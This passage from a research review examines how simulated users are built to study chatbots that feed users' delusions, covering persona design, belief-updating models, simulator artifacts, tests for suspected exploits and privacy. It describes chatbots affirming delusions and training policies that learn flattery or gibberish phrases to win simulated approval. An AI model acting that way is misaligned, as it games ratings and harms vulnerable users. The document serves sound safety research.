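A more recent design gives a language model an explicit state in words. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), for example, separates stable parts of the user's state, such as beliefs and values, from emotions and intentions, which respond to the current turn. Its simulator prompt keeps a written record of this state and carries it from one session to the next. The record is well suited to a spiral that lasts for weeks. But the prompt also instructs the simulated user to change beliefs slowly and "only with genuine justification", which would rule out a spiral if the language model followed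 that instruction. The prompt also suggests at most about 20 turns, even for open-ended conversations.

### Personas built from reported cases

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* begins with 18 reported cases, three for each of six harms, including psychosis. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what happened to the person. For each case, GPT-5 then wrote five variations for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, for a total of 2,160 scenarios.

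The messages in the psychosis scenarios follow a clinical model with four stages, from early signs such as social withdrawal to a schizophrenia-like illness. In the study behind that model, the risk of developing psychosis rose from 6% at the first stage to 49% at the last. GPT-5 wrote all of the user's messages before the chatbot under test had replied to any, so the simulated user deteriorates as planned no matter how good the replies are. This makes the chatbots easy to compare, but it assumes the outcome that a study of spirals should explain.

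The number of scenarios can also mislead, because all 360 psychosis scenarios come from three cases. Changing a man's age or income in a scenario does not show that an older or poorer man would react the same way. In the paper's breakdown, these characteristics contributed only about 3% of what explained whether replies were safe, far less than the choice of chatbot and the type and stage of harm. How a user changes probably deserves more research effort than his demographic details.

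In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) drew recurring vulnerabilities and triggers from 40 case reports and had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine them into 30 personas that nobody could trace to a real person. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, played each persona for 16 turns, so its messages could respond to the chatbot's. Each persona had two matched versions with the same distress, one with a delusion and one without.

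With a delusional user, Llama-3.3-70B gave some support to the delusion in 41% of its turns, and three smaller models did so in 53–61%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in less than 5%. Some models were also far less likely to direct a user in danger toward help when the distress was part of a delusion.

The simulated user's distress still follows a fixed timetable. In one version, the user spends four turns at each of four levels and reaches thoughts of self-harm or violence at turn 13, regardless of what the chatbot writes. This is sensible in a controlled comparison, because otherwise a better chatbot would face easier messages. But a chatbot trained with this timetable would get no reward for calming the user down. Two raters with clinical training checked samples of the messages and agreed well with the intended level of distress (kappa .81) but only moderately on whether a delusion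 was present (.57).

*AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (2026) simulates users who imitate real individuals' Reddit posts over 34 turns of conversation. On a measure of word use, the simulated users scored 0.75–0.80 for similarity to the person they imitated and 0.61–0.70 for similarity to a random user. This is reasonable evidence that they write like the people they imitate, but it doesn't show that they would change their minds for the same reasons.

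In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues object that none of the earlier simulated tests of delusion were based on real conversations between users and chatbots. Mehta and colleagues suggest training user simulators on such conversations. This would base the simulated belief changes on evidence rather than a researcher's guess. However, the available logs come from just 19 people, and a simulator trained on them would learn only how people write once things have gone badly.

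### Turning the accounts into features

In the Bayesian user model, the weight w can represent trust if it can change over time as well as differ between people. A new user who gives the chatbot's claims half their proper weight (w = 0.5) would need 23 net confirmations to pass 99% confidence. If months of useful help with emails and recipes raised w to 2, she would need 6. A single exchange about physics would look the same in both cases. Dohnány and colleagues cite one study in which people's beliefs on general knowledge questions shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. A user model may therefore need to let trust in the chatbot's competence grow separately from affection for it.

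Withdrawing from other people changes where a user's evidence comes from. Suppose the chatbot always confirms a user's theory, his friends always dispute it, and he gives both equal weight. If he hears from each equally often, his belief stays where it is. If he withdraws until only one message in five comes from his friends, he hears 16 confirmations and 4 objections in every 20 messages. That net gain of 12 confirmations is enough to move his belief from 50% to 99%, although the chatbot has become no more persuasive. A user model that includes no other people can't reproduce this effect, or the harm a chatbot does by advising someone to avoid his family.

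To represent regret, a simulated user must rate the same reply twice, once when he reads it and again after he has learned more. The policy should train on the first rating because a company would receive only that one. The researcher can use the second to measure the harm. Simulated users should not always come to regret a reply, since nobody knows how many people in a spiral never change their minds.

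The table lists six features that a user model needs to reproduce the reported spirals, with the evidence for each. A short test of whether a policy exploits people who already want validation does not need most of them.

| Feature | What the user model must do | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief updating | Become more or less sure of a claim depending on the replies | The beliefs of Brooks and others grew over days or months; Batista and Griffiths found that selected examples left people confident and wrong | The experiment used a trivial puzzle, so the speed of change in a spiral is unknown |
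| Memory across sessions | Carry beliefs, shared names and rituals into new conversations | Users in the chat logs pasted messages into new conversations to preserve "their" chatbot | The logs come from 19 people selected for harm |
| Growing trust | Give the chatbot's claims more weight as it proves useful or agreeable | Many users began with everyday tasks; Anthropic found more harm where users treated Claude as an authority | Nobody has measured trust over the course of a spiral |
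| Suspicion that fails to stop the spiral | Notice flattery, sometimes object to it, and sometimes carry on | Brooks and Torres both did so; Chandra and colleagues showed that even an ideal reasoner can | In the model, suspicion makes a spiral much less likely, and its real effect is unmeasured |
| Withdrawal from other people | Hear less from friends and family, or hide the belief from them | Torres cut off his family and Brooks played the matter down at home; Dohnány and colleagues cite studies linking heavy use to isolation | Isolation may lead to heavy use as well as result from it |
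| Present approval with later regret | Rate a reply highly now and condemn it after learning more | Users who seemed to adopt false beliefs gave Claude more thumbs up than average; many log donors later felt harmed | These are different people, and nobody has followed one user's ratings through a spiral |

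## How can a simulator artifact be told from a real human extreme?

A user model with memory, changeable beliefs and growing trust will sometimes react in extreme ways, and researchers then have to decide whether any real person would react like that. They mostly rely on their own sense of what is plausible, which would have led them to dismiss the known cases as unrealistic.

### The two errors of a plausibility filter

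A plausibility filter can discard an exploit that would work on some real people, or keep one that would work on nobody. An artifact can raise a false alarm, but it can also hide a real danger. If one meaningless phrase gets the maximum score, subtler flattery can't score any higher, so researchers never see whether the policy would have learned it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, a 2026 paper on training with simulated users, warns that a policy can exploit such artifacts and learn to seek the simulator's approval instead of success at its task.

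How much evidence a researcher should demand depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let p be the probability that an exploit would work on some real users, M the loss from discarding a real exploit, and K the loss from keeping a false one. She should keep the exploit when pM > (1 − p)K, which means p > K/(K + M). If missing a real exploit is ten times as bad as chasing a false one, she should keep any exploit for which p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A company about to release a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people might accept that ratio. Someone publishing an estimate of harm needs more confidence, because any false exploit she keeps would be counted in the estimate.

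Accuracy is a poor measure of a filter for simulator artifacts. Suppose a trained policy produces 100 strange exploits, of which 90 are artifacts. A filter that discards all 100 is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 real dangers.

### Typical users and believable users

A filter that keeps only what a typical user would do would discard real extremes. For example, a 1% cutoff would exclude the 0.07% of users who OpenAI estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The filter would also have rejected Allan Brooks's letters to security agencies and the behavior of one user in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected. That user discussed the drug DMT and new discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet seeking to unify figures from various religions.

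Believability seems a better standard, since a believable person can still be rare, but people are poor judges of it. *PersonaForge* (2026) asked annotators to guess whether the user in each of 64 transcripts was a person or an AI. They judged the users in the 16 real transcripts to be human only 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the best simulated users, and agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Sixteen transcripts are too few for a precise rate, but a filter based on these judgments would have discarded about a quarter of the real users.

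Clinical expertise only partly solves this problem. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine evaluators reviewed simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. The evaluators gave average ratings of 3.47 for whether a patient could pass as real and 4.27 for whether the harmful events in the simulation made clinical sense. These ratings reflect what the evaluators found convincing, and nobody checked them against how actual patients write to chatbots. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety evaluation that uses simulated users, acknowledges that the gold standard for realism is unclear. Clinicians may know therapy transcripts best, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot, so a clinician could rate a blunt message as unrealistic when it matches how users write.

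### How language models differ from the people they play

Direct comparisons with real users give better evidence than impressions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks with the same service chatbot. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer more information and make fewer accusations. The chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

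On an overall index of resemblance to real users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. A prompt based on the study's findings made one model more like people in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues tested the prompt on only 50 tasks, so better prompts may still work.

Simulated users also rate chatbots higher than people do. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% on how human the chatbot seemed. Higher ratings alone need not distort training, because adding one point to every rating leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. It matters more whether simulated users respond to changes in the chatbot's behavior as people would.

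*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users with Luna, a GPT-based simulator, using real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed the user's stated position. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. It reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that another language model judged false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users.

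Simulator errors can give false reassurance as well as false alarms. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer never sees it cross the edge. The chatbot agreed about what the observer sees, and the real user repeated the argument. Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong. A simulated Brooks with the same fault would tell the chatbot that chronoarithmics was nonsense, and researchers might conclude that nobody could fall for it.

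Huang's result is less certain than these percentages suggest. Language models labeled all the reactions, and one of two alternative judges found almost no difference between Luna and real users in how they responded to challenges and endorsements. The problem also varies by model. Two Claude simulators distinguished challenges from endorsements about as well as people did, but they pushed back far too often, after up to half of the challenges.

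Simulated customers complained too little, while Luna objected too much. This may be because the customers had assigned errands, whereas the users in Huang's conversations had opinions of their own. Both faults could also have the same origin, since companies train these models to be courteous and well informed, and real users are often neither.

Simulators can also be right on average and wrong about particular groups. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a chat, a language model read the real conversation so far and wrote the customer's next message. The model matched almost exactly how close eventual buyers were to buying, but it understated the resistance of eventual non-buyers, who showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and only 13.5% of the simulated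 ones.

Chen then told the simulator that it could be impatient or uninterested. Its average error fell to about a fifth, but mostly because it now made the buyers too reluctant. The gap between its errors for the two groups fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 standard deviations. In a study of spirals, a similar correction could make simulated users more skeptical on average but make the wrong users skeptical.

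The direction of the error also depends on the model. In *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose models played customers who could choose to give a merchant their contact details. They shared them in 5.8% to 79.7% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 51.24% for real customers. Models designed for role-play shared them in only 9.9% to 26.2%, so a model can stay in character and still make quite different decisions from the people it plays.

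### The excuse of the rare person

Someone who wants to keep a strange exploit can accept all these findings and still argue that the simulator resembles some real person. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so a reaction found in one person in a hundred million would still occur in eight of them. If this defense is always available, no response can count against a simulator, and a user model that responds favorably to gibberish is as good as any other. Williams and colleagues' appeal to small minorities of users has this problem because it sets no limit on how strange the minority can be.

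The outcome alone is weak evidence that a simulated user is realistic, because we can easily imagine someone who would thank a chatbot for almost anything. It is much harder to find a person who got there in the way the simulated user did. A researcher who compares a simulated user with Brooks should expect the simulated user to start with a question, hear praise, doubt it, ask for reassurance and receive something that looks like proof. The simulated user should also be able to lose the belief after getting good evidence from outside the conversation, as Brooks did. A mismatch at any of these steps is a reason to fault the simulator.

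TRACER offers a precedent for comparing how simulated and real conversations develop. Its simulator learns from real customers' changing interest during a conversation as well as their final decision, because conversations with the same ending can develop very differently. Chen and colleagues score the customer's interest at each turn of both conversations, then stretch the two sequences to fit each other without changing the order. They add up the remaining differences and penalize a difference in length separately.

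The same method could compare beliefs. Suppose a real user's confidence in a theory, on a scale from 1 to 5, goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. A simulated user who goes 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 has a difference of 0, because both 2s can match the real user's single 2. A simulated user who jumps straight from 1 to 5 also ends at 5, but the difference is 4 and the conversation is three turns shorter than the real one.

Requiring a simulated user's route to match a human one can be too strict when little evidence exists. A researcher who saw the simulated engineer in 2023, before the press reported Brooks's case, would have had no such human route to compare with his. She should have marked the exploit as unresolved. Researchers should investigate an exploit when human evidence is lacking and discard it when evidence shows that people react differently.

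### Five tests for a suspected exploit

None of these studies gives a complete procedure for judging a single exploit. The following five tests are a synthesis, though some have precedents in the literature.

1. **Human analogue:** Find a log, case report or experiment in which at least one person reacted in a similar way. A person whom the researcher can merely imagine does not count.
2. **Route and duration:** Compare the steps that led to the reaction, and how long they took, with the steps in the human case.
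3. **Meaning:** Reword the chatbot's reply without changing its meaning, then keep the key words and ruin the meaning. The user's approval should follow the meaning.
4. **Different simulator:** Replace the user model with one based on a different language model, and preferably also one trained on real users' messages.
5. **Human data:** Compare the reaction with what people do at the same point in real conversations, or run a study in which nobody risks serious harm.

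The meaning test needs care because real people also respond to wording. For example, users of one chatbot gave "Love" reactions to affectionate goodbyes. An effect is suspicious when a close paraphrase removes it, or when it persists in a reply that makes no sense.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) supports testing with a different simulator but also shows the limits of this approach. The researchers trained a chatbot with a language model that role-played users. Training raised the chatbot's score by 20 points out of 100 when it was tested with that same simulator, but by only 12 points when it was tested with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

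The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks with pairs of chatbots and choose between their replies. People preferred the chatbot trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained version 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time. The first chatbot had kept more than half of its gain in score when tested with a different simulator, yet people saw no clear improvement. Language models assigned the scores, so some of the gain may reflect their biases. The simulators were also all built from the same underlying model and may have shared its defects.

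Using a different model family helps, but *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests chatbots against a panel of nine simulated users, cautions that different families may share behavioral biases. Zhou and colleagues likewise write that agreement among simulators cannot replace a check with people. A failure under a second simulator isn't conclusive either, because that simulator may have its own fault, such as Luna's tendency to correct its character's beliefs.

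Researchers can use real logs to check a user model, though not to replace one. They can give the model the history from a real conversation and see whether its next message resembles the one the person wrote, as Chen and Huang did. They should repeat this at many points in many people's conversations, because a person could reasonably have written several different messages at any one point.

Human studies can confirm common reactions much more easily than they can rule out rare ones. If none of 300 participants shows a reaction, the true share could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a share as low as 0.07%, a study would need about 4,300 participants, none of whom showed the reaction. Even a study that large would provide little evidence about people in a delusional spiral unless it included some of them.

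### Applying the tests to three exploits

The first exploit is the phrase "as you wisely observed", which gets a top score from a user model even when the rest of the reply is gibberish. In the second, a user instantly praises advice to relapse, as in the therapy experiments of Williams and colleagues. In the third, a user thanks the chatbot for confirming a great discovery after 300 messages. Only the second comes from an experiment, so the table shows what researchers should expect for the other two.

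| Test | Odd phrase | Praise for advice to relapse | Praise after 300 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analogue | People like compliments, but there is no known case of approval for gibberish | People rate validation highly in milder situations | Brooks and several users in the chat logs held similar beliefs |
| Route and duration | The rating jumps immediately, whatever came before | One reply is enough if the user already wants permission | Matches if the belief grows through doubt and reassurance |
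| Meaning | Fails, because the phrase works without a meaningful reply | Probably passes, but needs checking | Passes if the user reacts differently to a retraction |
| Different simulator | Probably fails | Uninformative if both simulators receive the same instructions | A failure may come from the second simulator's knowledge |
| Human data | A short, harmless study could check it | A study of minor lapses could check part of it | Logs support the conversation but not the rating |
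| Decision | Discard and repair the user model | Keep, with a condition | Keep, with the rating marked as uncertain |

The odd phrase is hard to defend as an extreme form of flattery, because the reply is gibberish and even a vain person would notice that the chatbot had not answered him. The researcher should fix the user model and retrain the policy, because the policy may then find flattery that does work on people. If the phrase raised ratings only in otherwise sensible replies, she would have to test it on people before deciding whether it was an artifact.

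The relapse exploit sounds more ordinary, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic advice highly, which makes the simulated reaction plausible but does not show that someone trying to stay sober would thank a chatbot for suggesting a drink. The speed is less of a problem, because the simulated user already wants approval and the chatbot does not have to change his mind.

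However, Williams and colleagues told the user model what such a person would like to hear. A second simulator with the same instructions would probably give the same ratings, but this would only show that it followed the instructions. A better test would give several simulators the person's history, without stating how he rates replies, and compare their ratings. Researchers could also ask people who are trying to limit their spending or phone use to rate replies that excuse a small lapse, both immediately and a week later.

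Until someone does this, the relapse exploit supports only the conditional claim that, if some users want permission to relapse and reward the chatbot for giving it, training can teach the policy to give it to them. The result is not evidence that a chatbot can persuade a contented, sober person to start drinking.

The third exploit has the closest human analogue. Length alone does not show belief, because an overly polite simulator might thank the chatbot 300 times without believing anything. A researcher could test for belief by having the chatbot retract the discovery at message 300. A merely polite user model would thank it again, and one like Luna might agree that the discovery had always been wrong. A user who believed in the discovery would be more likely to argue, panic or demand an explanation, as Brooks did when his belief began to collapse.

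The simulated user's rating remains uncertain because the known users' ratings are missing. Anthropic's data make a high rating reasonable, but the researcher should also run the test with a user who keeps talking and never rates anything.

The simulated engineer falls between these examples because he holds Brooks's belief but didn't come to it gradually. The researcher should make the engineer's beliefs change more slowly and retrain the policy, rather than delete him, because people like him are known to exist but are much harder to convince than he is.

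### Reporting rare users separately

Once an exploit passes enough of these tests, researchers still need to make sure averaging doesn't hide it. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and researchers score the harm to each from 0 to 100. Training makes the chatbot slightly better for almost everyone but teaches it to encourage delusions in 0.1% of users.

| Group | Users | Average harm before training | Average harm after training |
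|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users | 1,000 | 2 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 2 | 1 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.09 |

Average harm falls by almost half, but a thousand people suffer severe harm. A company that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that training had made the chatbot safer.

Small proportional samples can miss rare users in testing as well as in training. Here, a random sample of 1,000 simulated users has a 37% chance of including no susceptible users. Researchers could instead simulate 500 users from each group, report the two results separately, and weight them by each group's share only when they need an overall figure.

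This also separates whether a harm can happen from how often it happens. The expected number of susceptible users harmed is N × s × h, where N is the number of users, s is the share who are susceptible, and h is the share of susceptible users whom the chatbot harms. A testbed can estimate h, at least for its simulated users, but s has to come from data about real people. If h is 60% and s is between 0.01% and 0.1%, the chatbot would harm between 60 and 600 people in every million users. This tenfold uncertainty about prevalence is no reason to doubt that the exploit works.

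Oversampling rare users is safe when testing a finished policy but not when training one, because a policy trained on a population in which half the users seek validation may learn to validate everyone. To find out what training would do in practice, researchers have to vary the share of validation-seeking users and report how the result changes. They can then test each trained policy on equal numbers of users who seek validation and users who don't.

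A simulator's realism also needs to be reported separately for each group. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a service chatbot's success rates with simulated and real customers. For American participants, the rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across levels of difficulty. The average difference was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore be a reasonable substitute for one group and a poor one for another, even for a routine task like returning a purchase. Nobody has published a comparable figure for people in a delusional spiral.

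A report could list which exploits passed the tests, which remain unresolved and which the researchers discarded, with the reason for each decision. Other researchers could then reconsider a discarded exploit if a similar human case appeared later.

### Famous cases, consent and privacy

Requiring a human analogue gives a lot of weight to the few people whose stories reached journalists or researchers. A testbed with fifty versions of Brooks would contain only one well-documented way of falling into a spiral. The themes researchers choose can also leave people out. The personas of Aquilina and colleagues had only three kinds of delusion, involving a sentient AI, emotional dependence on an AI or a spiritual mission, which leaves out a man who believes he has found a new kind of mathematics.

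Another drawback of using famous cases as tests is that recent language models may have been trained on accounts of them. A chatbot could reject Brooks's theory because it appeared in the training data, yet be no safer for the next person with a different theory. To avoid this, researchers can change the subject of the belief while keeping the way it develops. Zhou and colleagues also recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another. The main collection of spiral logs has only 19 users, so splitting it would leave very few people in either set.

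Simulated users can also turn into caricatures. *VERA-MH* warns that they may reinforce harmful stereotypes instead of representing complex people, especially when a persona combines several social identities. It would be safer to define a susceptible group by what its members do, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance about a belief, than by a diagnosis or demographic profile.

Privacy makes it harder to check a user model's route to a false belief against real chats. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifiers in the chat logs, and eight team members then read the selected passages and removed what the software had missed. They released passages of up to 20 messages but withheld longer ones because they could not reliably remove identifying details from them. The route may take hundreds of messages, so outsiders cannot check it against the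 released data.

The recombined personas of Aquilina and colleagues protect privacy, but a mixed persona has no single real history to compare it with. As a compromise, the team that holds the original logs could test other researchers' user models on its own computers and publish only the scores. This would keep the conversations private, but everyone would have to trust that team's work.

People who agree to share their chat logs for research on harm have not clearly agreed to every later use. Moore and colleagues recruited volunteers for a study of how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. A user model trained on the volunteers' logs would imitate how they came to trust a chatbot, and someone could use it to train a more manipulative chatbot. Researchers should ask for separate permission before building such a model and restrict who can use it.

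Some people in the logs cannot give that permission. Relatives supplied some of the material, at least one user has died, and long conversations are likely to mention friends and family who never agreed to take part. Those who do consent may still not want a recognizable simulation of themselves to continue past the point where they stopped. In a testbed, a character based on a real man could go on to threaten his family or harm himself, and readers of a published transcript might believe that the man had done so.
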